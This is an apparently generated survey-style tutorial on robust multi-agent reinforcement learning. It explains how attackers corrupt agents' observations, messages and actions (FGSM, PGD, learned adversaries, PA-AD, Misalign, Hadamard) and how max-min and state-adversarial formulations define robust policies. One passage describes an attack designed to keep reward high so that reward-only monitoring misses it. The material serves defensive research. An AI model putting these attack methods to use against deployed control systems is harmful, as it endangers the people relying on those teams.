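# Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning under corrupted observations and uncertain environment models

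## Agents, observations, environment models and messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn in a shared environment. Each agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase their reward over time. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, Li, Mao and colleagues trained teams of agents to work robot hands, fly groups of quadrotors, set traffic signals and regulate voltage in a power grid. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the sensors work and the physics does not change.

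Outside the simulator, a sensor may fail, or an attacker may alter its readings. The real environment may respond to actions differently from the simulated one, and someone may tamper with the messages that agents send each other. Research on robust MARL examines how much a team's performance drops under such conditions and how training can limit the drop.

### One time step of cooperative navigation

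*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes cooperative navigation, a small task that researchers still use as a test bed. Three agents move on a plane and have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and nobody tells them which agent should take which landmark. In the maintained version documented in the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, an episode lasts 25 steps by default, and at each step an agent stays put or pushes left, right, down or up.

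In this example, a step begins with the landmarks at (−0.8, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0), and agents 1, 2 and 3 at rest at (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0). These positions and velocities make up the true state.

Agent 1 receives an observation instead of the full state. The observation is a vector of 18 numbers containing the agent's own velocity and position (four numbers), the positions of the landmarks relative to itself (six), the positions of the other agents relative to itself (four), and four slots for incoming messages. Landmark 1 appears in this vector at (−0.3, 0) and agent 2 at (0.5, 0.2). The observation is partial because it omits the other agents' velocities, and optional settings restrict it further to the nearest neighbours. An observation attack changes what an agent perceives without changing the true state. For example, agent 1 may receive a vector that places agent 2 on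 top of landmark 1 while agent 2 is still at (0, 0.2).

In the original task, the message slots carry no information because the agents have no action for sending messages. Some researchers have added a channel. *HAMMER* (2021) modifies the task so that a central agent receives every agent's observation and learns what to send back. In the running example, suppose each agent broadcasts the coordinates of the landmark it is heading for, so agent 2 sends (0, 0.6). A message attack changes what one agent receives from another. Here, agent 1 receives (−0.8, 0) instead and concludes that agent 2 is heading for landmark 1. In this family of tasks, the Farama Foundation places received messages inside the observation vector, so a message attack is formally an observation attack on the last four numbers. However, attackers and defenders have options with a sender and a channel that they don't have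 with a sensor.

All three agents now act at the same time, with agent 1 pushing left, agent 2 pushing up, and agent 3 pushing right. An action attack overrides an agent's choice. For example, agent 1 might choose left, but its motor pushes right.

The environment then produces a reward and a next state. *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) gives the reward as

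$$r_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_{i}\lVert A_i-L_j\rVert ,$$

where $A_i$ is the position of agent $i$ and $L_j$ that of landmark $j$, with a further −1 for a collision. At the positions above, the nearest agents are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 away from the three landmarks, which makes −0.9. (The Farama Foundation version charges collisions only to the agents that collide, and weights the two parts equally by default. In the running example the whole team shares both parts.)

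The environment model is the set of rules that turn a state and three actions into a reward and a next state. Model uncertainty is a possible gap between the rules used in training and the real ones. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, a push that moved agent 1 by 0.10 in training may move it by 0.07. The agent's observations are still accurate, but the behavior it learned no longer suits the motors. An attacker can cause such a change deliberately, but *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) notes that it can also arise unintentionally from differences between the training and production environments.

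### Policies, values and games

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Because one observation leaves part of the state hidden, agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ normally gives the probability of each action $a_i$ based on the history $h_i$ of the agent's observations and actions so far. Many implementations use only the latest observation, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) warns that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it. The agents' policies together form the joint policy $\pi$.

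The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.95$, the setting of Lowe and colleagues, a reward on the last of 25 steps counts 29% as much as the same reward on the first. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return of a joint policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. When agents cannot see the state, researchers define value on the history instead and average over the states that the history leaves possible. A false reading stays in the history, so it can mislead an agent that uses memory for many steps after the attacker has stopped.

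In a Markov game, or stochastic game, the rewards and the next state depend on the actions of all agents. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$. The agents' rewards may align or conflict. A joint action contains one action from each agent, so three agents with five actions each have $5^3=125$ joint actions.

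A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is the cooperative case in which each agent sees only part of the state and all agents share one reward. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and the probability of each observation given the new state and the joint action. The running example is a Dec-POMDP. Even without an attacker, solving a Dec-POMDP optimally over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. By his rough count, an agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $|O_i|$ possible observations has $|A_i|^{|O_i|^{H}}$ deterministic policies over $H$ steps. With five actions, two observations and three steps, each agent has $5^8=390{,}625$ policies, and three agents have about $6\times10^{16}$ joint policies. Practical algorithms therefore look for a good joint policy without trying to search all of them.

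When agents have different rewards, "best joint policy" has no obvious meaning, and the usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its own return by deviating alone. A team that shares one reward can also be in a Nash equilibrium and still do worse than it could. For example, three agents can be assigned to three landmarks in six ways, and in a long enough episode each assignment is an equilibrium, even one that sends agents 1 and 3 across the plane to each other's landmark. If agent 1 alone turned back, it would share landmark 1 with agent 3 and leave landmark 3 empty.

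Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use any information, including the true state and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history. The method of Lowe and colleagues gives each agent a policy network, which takes only that agent's observation, and a critic, which learns to estimate value from the observations and actions of all agents. They chose this design because each agent's environment seems to shift while its teammates are still learning. When every agent's actions are included as input, the transition probabilities stay the same even if the teammates' policies change. Only the policy networks are deployed, so each agent has just its own history and any messages it receives, and no component with a full view of the state that could reveal a false reading.

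### How one agent's error changes the problem for the rest

Suppose an attacker makes agent 1 see agent 2 on landmark 1. Agent 1 treats that landmark as covered and heads for landmark 2, where agent 2 is also going. If both continue, they collide there, and the closest agent to landmark 1 is 1.0 away. The team then loses about 2 points per step, whereas with full coverage it would lose none. Although agent 2 has received only accurate observations, its best action has changed. It should now turn back and cover landmark 1. Whether it does probably depends on whether it encountered teammates going off course during training.

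The same point holds in the formalism. What agent 2 experiences as its environment is the transition rule averaged over its teammates' choices,

$$P_2(s'\mid s,a_2)=\sum_{a_1,a_3}\Pr(a_1,a_3\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2,a_3).$$

A false observation for agent 1 changes the probabilities of $a_1$, which changes $P_2$. An observation attack on one agent is therefore a change of environment model for its teammate. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly write that a trustworthy team needs reliable interaction between policies as well as reliable individual policies, and that this becomes harder as agents are added.

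In StarCraft II, a combat game used as a benchmark for cooperative teams, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) cut a team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% by altering one member's observations (*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an attack that also targets a single victim and reduces a five-unit team's reward further than their method did. An agent can also harm its team through its actions alone. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a hostile unit hid behind its own team, and its behaviour disrupted its teammates' decisions enough for the enemy to defeat them. All these results come from simulated battles in StarCraft II, where losing one unit's contribution affects the rest of the fight, so the drop in performance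 may be different in other tasks.

### Timing and knowledge of the attacker

Attacks can occur during training or at test time. A training-time attack corrupts the experience from which agents learn. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, flipping the sign of the larger rewards led agents to flee, because harming the enemy now brought a penalty and dying ended any chance of reward. A test-time attack targets trained policies without altering their training. Research on robust MARL usually concerns test-time attacks, and *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of 57 papers on attacks and defences, covers only these. Adversarial training is a defence in which developers attack their own team during training so that it learns to cope.

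Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the policy network and can use its gradients to compute which way to push each input. A black-box attacker can't see inside the network and has to rely on the agents' visible behaviour or their responses to trial inputs. Standen and colleagues also include attackers who use no information about the target. One such attack adds random noise to every agent's observations, and *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) uses it as a baseline for a more sophisticated black-box method. Attackers have different aims as well. Some want to cause a particular action or state, while others want any change in behaviour. Most work on teams assumes that the attacker wants to minimise the return.

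### Perturbation budgets

An attacker who could replace an observation with any other could hide everything the agent needs, and no policy would help. Researchers therefore restrict the attacker to a perturbation set, the false observations that may replace a true observation $o$, and call the set's size the budget. The false observation is $\hat o=o+\delta$, and researchers commonly limit $\delta$ in one of two ways.

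An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the largest change to any coordinate. With $\max_k|\delta_k|\le 0.1$, the attacker can shift all 18 numbers at once, each by at most 0.1. In the version of the task used in *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents and landmarks start inside a square two units wide, so 0.1 is a twentieth of its width. The attacker can make agent 2 appear anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 to the right of agent 1, but those positions are all far from landmark 1. Changes this small do harm when a decision is close. For example, if an agent stands 0.45 to the left of one landmark and 0.55 to the right of another, the attacker can make the farther one look nearer.

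An $\ell_0$ budget limits how many coordinates the attacker can change, but not by how much. With a budget of two, the attacker can change agent 2's relative position from (0.5, 0.2) to (−0.3, 0), which places it exactly on landmark 1, and leave the other 16 numbers correct. This resembles one broken or hijacked sensor, whereas an attack under the $\ell_\infty$ budget resembles slight miscalibration everywhere, and a policy that withstands one may fail under the other.

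For a team, the attack budget must also include the number of agents attacked. Li and colleagues tested observation attacks with a budget of 0.1 on every agent and 0.2 on a single agent, and found that robustness to one did not reliably imply robustness to the other.

Within the same budget, a worst-case change to an agent's observation can affect its decision much more than random noise. Suppose an agent's preference between two actions is a sum of its 18 inputs, each with weight 1 or −1. If each input shifts randomly by +0.1 or −0.1, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about $0.1\sqrt{18}\approx0.42$. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that all the shifts add up, moving the sum by $18\times0.1=1.8$. This is more than four times as far, and the ratio grows with the number of inputs. Real policy networks are not linear, but the same reasoning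 explains why a team can perform well under random noise and still fail badly under attack. The change that does the most damage at the current step may also not be the most damaging over a whole episode. Li and colleagues therefore tested Gaussian noise, a greedy gradient-based attack and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

### The max-min objective

Ordinary training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return in the simulator. Robust training looks for the joint policy whose return is highest when conditions are the worst that the budget allows:

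$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ J(\pi,u),\qquad J(\pi,u)=\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big].$$

Here $u$ is one way things may go wrong, such as an attacker's rule for falsifying observations or messages, or an environment model. The set $\mathcal U$ contains every $u$ the designer wants to guard against. The team commits to its policy first, and $u$ is then the worst case in $\mathcal U$ for that policy.

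In an invented example, policy A earns −20 undisturbed, −24 under random noise and −60 under the worst attack, while policy B earns −26, −27 and −34. The max-min objective selects B, which earns 6 points less than A in every undisturbed episode. An average over undisturbed and noisy episodes would select A. The choice of criterion therefore matters when comparing results. Li and colleagues, for instance, define robustness as the expected return over a distribution of disturbances, but for changes to the environment they report the worst of 50 sampled runs. When agents have separate rewards, there is no single $J$ to maximise, and each agent has its own worst case.

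The inner minimum is usually impossible to compute exactly. The team's return against any particular attacker gives only an upper bound on it, because an untested attacker may reduce the return much further. A lower bound requires a proof. A certificate is a proven bound on an agent's action or return that holds for every attack within the stated budget.

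## How an attacker corrupts what a team observes

Published attacks approximate the inner minimum of the max-min objective by searching for false observations that lower the return as far as the budget allows. The simplest attacks consider one time step at a time, and more elaborate ones plan over a whole episode. Against a team, the attacker must also choose which agents' observations to falsify.

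### Gradient attacks on a single step

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from image classification and applied it to reinforcement learning. The attacker treats the action $a^*$ that the policy prefers on the true observation as the correct one. The loss $J(o)=-\log\pi(a^*\mid o)$ then grows as the policy becomes less likely to choose $a^*$. The attacker leaves the network's weights alone and differentiates the loss with respect to the observation. The resulting gradient shows, for each input, which direction raises the loss, and FGSM moves every input in that direction by the full budget:

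$$\hat o=o+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o)\big).$$

If the loss were linear in the observation, no other change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ would raise it more.

Gradient-based attacks need an extra step for some policies. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return of each action, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest one. A tiny change to the observation usually doesn't change the chosen action, so the gradient of that choice with respect to the observation is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax function to turn the Q-values into probabilities, only for computing the attack.

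One study tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8 bits. When the limit was on the total change instead of the change per pixel, the attack altered a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) finds that FGSM succeeds with much smaller perturbations than random noise does.

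Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$o^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big[o^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o^{(k)})\big)\Big].$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the perturbation set. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its true value and then to the range the sensor can report. For example, with a true value of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, three steps of 0.04 would reach 0.62, which the projection reduces to 0.60. If the sensor never reports more than 0.55, the projection reduces the value further, to 0.55. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), where agents find routes across a grid, all inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker can only lower an input that is already 1.

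Both methods make the preferred action less likely without regard to which action replaces it, so the replacement may be almost as good. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a particular action and follows the gradient towards it, but then needs to know which action would do the most damage.

### Attackers that plan over an episode

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an attacker that only blocks the best action at each step with one that gradually steers the agent into a trap.

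Planning of this kind is itself a reinforcement learning problem, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They consider a single agent that sees the full state and has a frozen policy $\pi$. From the attacker's point of view, this policy is just another part of the environment. The attacker sees the state $s$, and its "action" is to choose a false state $\hat s$ from the perturbation set. The agent acts on $\hat s$, and the environment moves on from the true state:

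$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Since the next state depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the one-player case of a Markov game. Under mild conditions an MDP has an optimal policy, which here is the most damaging attack possible, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can search for it. In a team, the teammates' frozen policies are also part of the attacker's environment. If the agents use memory, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory, because the effect of a false observation depends on earlier observations.

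Zhang and colleagues first demonstrated the idea on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The attacker could shift the agent's reported position by one cell. Without an attacker, the agent always reached the goal, but the optimal attack made it hit a trap repeatedly. The agent stored its policy in a table, so the failure came from a fragile policy, not from a neural network's oversensitivity to its inputs.

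For larger problems, the attacker is a network trained to output a perturbation, which is then projected into the budget. The attacker must be able to run the agent's policy many times but doesn't need its gradients. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward was 5,687 without an attack, 5,261 under random noise, and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

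The attack is difficult because the attacker must choose a value for every input. With the preprocessing that Huang and colleagues used, an Atari observation has $4\times84\times84=28{,}224$ numbers, while the agent has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues exploit this difference with Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD). A false observation affects the game only through the action probabilities it produces, so the attacker can first decide how those probabilities should change and then look for an observation that changes them that way. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the change, and an "actor", which needs no training, uses gradients to look for the observation.

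Against a deterministic policy, the director simply names an action $\hat a$, and the actor looks for the observation that gives this action the largest lead over all others:

$$\max_{\hat s\in\mathcal B(s)}\Big(\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal B(s)$ is the perturbation set. Against a stochastic policy, the director chooses a direction in which to move the action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far in that direction as the budget permits. Sun and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always lies at this outer limit. An optimal director therefore yields an optimal attack, provided that the actor solves its own problem exactly. In practice, both solutions are approximate.

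In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. A single-step gradient attack lowered it to −10, and an attacker that chose every pixel, trained for the same number of steps as PA-AD, left it at 20. PA-AD's advantage is smaller when observations are short. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with a 17-number state, the attacker of Zhang and colleagues did slightly better, lowering the score to −660 against PA-AD's −356. In Ant, which has a 111-number state, PA-AD lowered the score to −2,580.

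These comparisons also show that a measured worst case can be much better than the true one. One Ant agent trained against learned attackers still scored 3,765 under the attack of Zhang and colleagues, but PA-AD reduced its score to 220 with the same budget.

### The two-step attack on a StarCraft team

Lin and colleagues had already attacked a team in this order in 2020, choosing the target action first and the perturbation second. Their team of two Stalkers and three Zealots trained with QMIX, which combines the agents' individual Q-values into an estimate of the team's return. One Stalker was the victim. QMIX learns its estimates on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, so they are poor predictions of what happens when one agent misbehaves. The action with the lowest estimate is therefore not necessarily the most harmful.

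Lin and colleagues first trained a separate policy to choose actions for the Stalker that would minimise the team's reward, while keeping its four teammates' policies fixed. They then altered the Stalker's observation until it preferred the target action. This was harder than with images, because changing one input often raised or lowered the values of all actions together. They changed inputs in pairs, picking pairs that raised the target action's value while lowering the values of the others, and took larger steps when small ones failed.

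The attack that cut the team's win rate to 0% also lowered its average reward from 20 to 9.4. Directly controlling the Stalker lowered the reward to 9.35, so falsifying what it saw was almost as effective. The attack typically made the Stalker hide until its team was nearly beaten, then move towards the enemy and be killed.

However, most of this damage didn't require a clever attacker. When the Stalker acted at random, the reward was 11.1 and the team won only 3.4% of its games. The perturbations were also not tiny, as the absolute changes added up to 8.3 on average over 96 inputs that range from −1 to 1.

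The experiment also showed a weakness in planning the action separately from the perturbation. With a small fixed step size of 0.1, the team still won 81% to 83% of its games when the attacker used the learned targets, but only 2% when it targeted the action with the lowest Q-value. An attacker gains little from choosing the most damaging action if it can't make the victim take it. Lin and colleagues therefore penalised targets whose Q-values were far below that of the preferred action. PA-AD deals with the problem more directly, because its director trains with the actor in place and learns from what the victim actually does.

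*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the two-step approach to several compromised agents in teams that must respect safety limits. A critic first helps select a harmful joint action, and PGD then alters each compromised agent's observation to push the agent towards its part of that action. One variant maximises the predicted safety cost. Another selects actions that keep the predicted task reward high, so a developer who monitors only the reward may not notice the attack.

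### Choosing the agents to attack

Lin and colleagues fixed their victim in advance, but the most damaging agent to attack may change during an episode. In cooperative navigation, an agent that is about to cover the last free landmark matters more than one that has already settled. The number of possible groups of victims also grows quickly, and an attacker who can corrupt 5 of 27 agents has 80,730 groups to choose from. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats selecting the most vulnerable group as an NP-hard problem and approximates it with greedy search and reinforcement learning. The selected agents in that paper follow worst-case policies, but an attacker who corrupts observations faces the same combinatorial choice.

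Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, avoid the search by making the choice of victims continuous. Their attacker learns a model of the environment from recorded data and looks for perturbations that bring the predicted next state as close as possible to a known failure state, such as the one with the lowest recorded reward. A second network assigns each agent a weight between 0 and 1, which scales its perturbation. Gradient descent adjusts weights and perturbations together, and the attacker then perturbs only the agents with the largest weights. Pham and colleagues report that selecting victims this way increased the drop in reward by up to 80% in simulated robot and particle environments. A crude environment model was enough in Ant, where one trained on 200,000 samples for a single pass worked about as well as one trained on a million samples for 100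 passes.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* uses reinforcement learning instead. At every step, its attacker, AdapAM, picks one agent and then a harmful action for it. With three agents and five actions, there are 15 options. Since the attacker can't inspect the team's networks, it trains proxy agents to imitate the team and computes the perturbation on the proxies.

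Attacking one agent at a time is harder to notice, but whether it does more damage than a smaller perturbation of every agent depends on how strongly each agent prefers its best action. In the earlier linear example, an attack can shift an agent's preference between two actions by up to 18 times the budget. With three such agents, a budget of 0.05 on each shifts every preference by 0.9, while a budget of 0.15 on one agent shifts that agent's preference by 2.7. If every agent prefers its best action by a margin of 2, the spread-out attack changes no actions and the concentrated attack changes one. If the margins are 0.5, the spread-out attack changes all three agents' actions.

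### Making teammates disagree

The attacks described so far all use the team's policies or an imitation of them. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) asked whether an attacker could succeed without either. Their attacker never sees actions, rewards or policies and has no access to the training environment. One version can read and alter the agents' observations, while the other can only add perturbations without reading anything. They tested the attacks on 22 tasks: 10 foraging tasks on a grid, 6 tasks moving shelves in a warehouse and 6 StarCraft battles with 5 to 27 agents.

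The attacker has no policy to push towards a bad action, so Andam and colleagues have it make the agents' observations inconsistent with each other instead. Cooperation often depends on agents seeing the same situation. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are 0.50 and 0.55 away from a landmark, and the nearer one is meant to cover it. If both wrongly see agent 2 as nearer, agent 2 goes and the team loses very little. If only agent 2 makes this mistake, both go, and another landmark may stay uncovered. In StarCraft, a team usually concentrates its fire on the weakest enemy, which fails if each unit sees a different enemy as the weakest.

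The Misalign attack measures consistency by how well one agent's observation can be predicted from the others'. A network $f_\theta$ learns this prediction from recorded observations, and PGD then looks for the perturbations that make its error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert f_\theta(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

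where $o_{-i}$ contains every observation except agent $i$'s. The error is only a proxy for harm, because the attack may scramble an input that no agent relies on.

An attacker who can't read observations can use the Hadamard attack, which pushes the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions, since more than two agents can't all be pushed in opposite directions. With four inputs and a budget of 0.1 per input, the attacker might add (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) to three agents' observations. Any two of these vectors are perpendicular, and every entry uses the full budget. For larger observations, the attacker can get such vectors by multiplying the rows of a Hadamard matrix, which contains only 1 and −1, by the budget.

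Andam and colleagues compared Misalign and Hadamard with a white-box attack and with an attack that trained a copy of the policy by imitation. In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat the imitation attack despite using less information. Misalign also beat the imitation attack at many budgets in five of the six StarCraft tasks and came close to the white-box attack in two. Hadamard was hardly better than the best random noise in three StarCraft tasks. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations were enough to train the prediction network.

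The attacks also delayed teams. In a foraging task where agents see the whole 8×8 grid, Misalign made episodes 52% longer at a budget of 0.2 and 286% longer at 0.75, the largest budget tested. When all agents had to collect food together, a budget of 0.2 made episodes 104% longer. In an 8×8 task where agents saw only the adjacent squares, episodes became at most 12% longer. The agents' observations overlap less in that task, so the prediction network has less to learn from.

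Andam and colleagues then attacked only some of the agents, choosing those whose observations the network could predict best. Misalign remained strong when it targeted at least half the team. Choosing Hadamard's targets this way instead of at random lowered the return further, on average by 11.5% of its undisturbed value in foraging and by about 6% in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks. The largest additional loss was 58%, but in a few settings this selection slightly weakened the attack. The budget per agent stayed the same, so these tests don't show whether an attacker with a fixed total budget should concentrate it on fewer agents.

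### Realistic and convenient assumptions

The attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | Needed in advance | Needed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (Huang and colleagues) | The policy's weights, or a policy trained for the same task | The true observation |
| Learned attacker (Zhang and colleagues) | Many episodes with the frozen policy, including rewards | The true state |
| PA-AD (Sun and colleagues) | The same, plus the policy's weights | The true state |
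| Two-step attack (Lin and colleagues) | Episodes with the team, including rewards, and the victim's weights | The victim's observation |
| AdapAM (*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*) | Observation–action pairs, rewards and control of the victim's actions | The true state and the victim's observation |
| Misalign (Andam and colleagues) | Recorded observations | All observations |
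| Hadamard (Andam and colleagues) | The number of agents and the size and range of their observations | Nothing |

Full access is realistic for developers testing their own team because they have the weights and the simulator. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* computes its test attacks from the defended network, a sensible way to look for the worst case. Assuming that an outsider has the same access is mostly a convenience, but keeping the weights secret offers only limited protection. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another trained for the same game. The attacks were weaker but still lowered the score substantially in most games. This kind of attacker needs access to the training environment.

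A "black-box" attack can also require a lot of access. AdapAM does not use the internals of the team's networks, but it assumes that the attacker can override the victim's actions while preparing the attack, as a driver might take over from an autonomous car. Like the single-agent attackers in the table, it also selects its victim using the true state, which the agents themselves cannot see in a Dec-POMDP.

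Andam and colleagues assume the attacker knows less. They compare reading and altering observations to intercepting network traffic, and blind perturbation to feeding false signals to a GPS receiver. Their attacker still has to add a chosen number to nearly every input of each targeted agent, and they don't explain how it gains that ability. A false GPS signal would shift a position, but it wouldn't let the attacker set an enemy's apparent health separately. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker has broken into one agent, which is easier to justify in this respect because someone who controls one robot's software may be able to change all of its inputs.

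## What counts as a solution when observations can be corrupted

The max-min objective gives each joint policy a single number, but a policy's worst-case value depends on the state in which an episode starts. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this does not matter because some policy is best from every starting state. When an attacker can falsify observations, such a policy may not exist, so researchers have proposed different definitions of a solution.

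### One agent and one adversary

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which adds an adversary to a single agent's decision problem. Like the learned attackers described earlier, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a report $\hat s$ from the perturbation set $\mathcal B(s)$, but the environment still transitions from $s$. Neither the agent nor the adversary has memory.

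For a fixed agent policy, the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\bar V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in\mathcal B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\bar V_\pi(s')\big].$$

The bracket contains the reward and the discounted worst-case value of the next state. The sums average over the agent's action and the environment's response, and the minimum selects the most damaging reported observation. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\bar V_\pi$ multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ each time, so the guesses converge to the exact value. Learned attackers approximate the same minimum in problems too large to store the values in a table.

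No comparable equation yields the best agent policy. In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action for each state separately, but in an SA-MDP it chooses a response to each observation, and several true states can produce the same one. Changing the response to suit one of those states also changes the agent's behaviour in the others.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with three states and two actions. Action 1 is right in states 2 and 3, and action 2 is right in state 1. If the adversary reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, an agent that follows this rule gets every choice wrong. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) calculated values for this example at $\gamma=0.99$ in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 0 from state 1 and 100 from state 2 or 3, whatever the adversary reports.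 An agent that flips a coin earns 50 from every state.

A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from state 3 and at least 50 from state 1. Earning 100 from state 3 means taking action 1 at every step, even when the adversary reports state 1. But an agent that takes action 1 when it sees that report earns nothing from state 1 if the adversary reports truthfully. Zhang and colleagues used the example to prove that an optimal memoryless policy doesn't always exist. They also proved that a random policy can do better than any deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. Randomising helps here because the adversary can't mislead an agent that ignores the reports.

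### A team in which each agent has its own adversary

Han, Su and colleagues (2022) extended the model to teams in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* In their state-adversarial Markov game, $N$ agents share one reward, and each has its own adversary. Adversary $i$ sees the true state $s$ and draws a report $\hat s_i$ for agent $i$ from the perturbation set $\mathcal B_i(s)$, which always includes $s$. Agent $i$ then acts on $\hat s_i$ alone. Without an attack, every agent would see the full state, so the model excludes the partial observability of a Dec-POMDP and isolates the effect of false observations.

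The joint perturbation set contains every combination of individual reports:

$$\mathcal B(s)=\mathcal B_1(s)\times\dots\times\mathcal B_N(s).$$

For example, if the true state is $s_1$, adversary 1 might report $s_1$ or $s_2$, and adversary 2 might report $s_1$ or $s_3$. The two reports match in only one of the four possible pairs.

Adversary $i$'s policy $\chi_i(\hat s_i\mid s)$ gives the probability of each report in each true state. Together the adversaries' policies form $\chi$, and the worst-case value of a joint policy $\pi$ is

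$$\bar V_\pi(s)=\min_{\chi}V_{\pi,\chi}(s),$$

where $V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$ is the team's expected discounted return from $s$ when the agents follow $\pi$ and the adversaries follow $\chi$.

Some $\chi$ always achieves this minimum from every state at once. Han and colleagues proved this by treating all the adversaries as a single player, which faces an ordinary MDP, as a learned attacker does. The adversaries can therefore choose the most damaging reports for each state separately. The agents can't tailor their responses to each state in this way because they don't know which state they are in.

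### A fixed adversary and an adaptive one

If $\chi$ is fixed, the game becomes a Dec-POMDP in which each report is an observation and $\chi$ gives its probability in each state. A designer who knew how the reports would be falsified could apply any Dec-POMDP method, at least in a small problem. With an adaptive adversary, the observation probabilities depend on the team's policy, so the designer cannot give them to such a method as an input.

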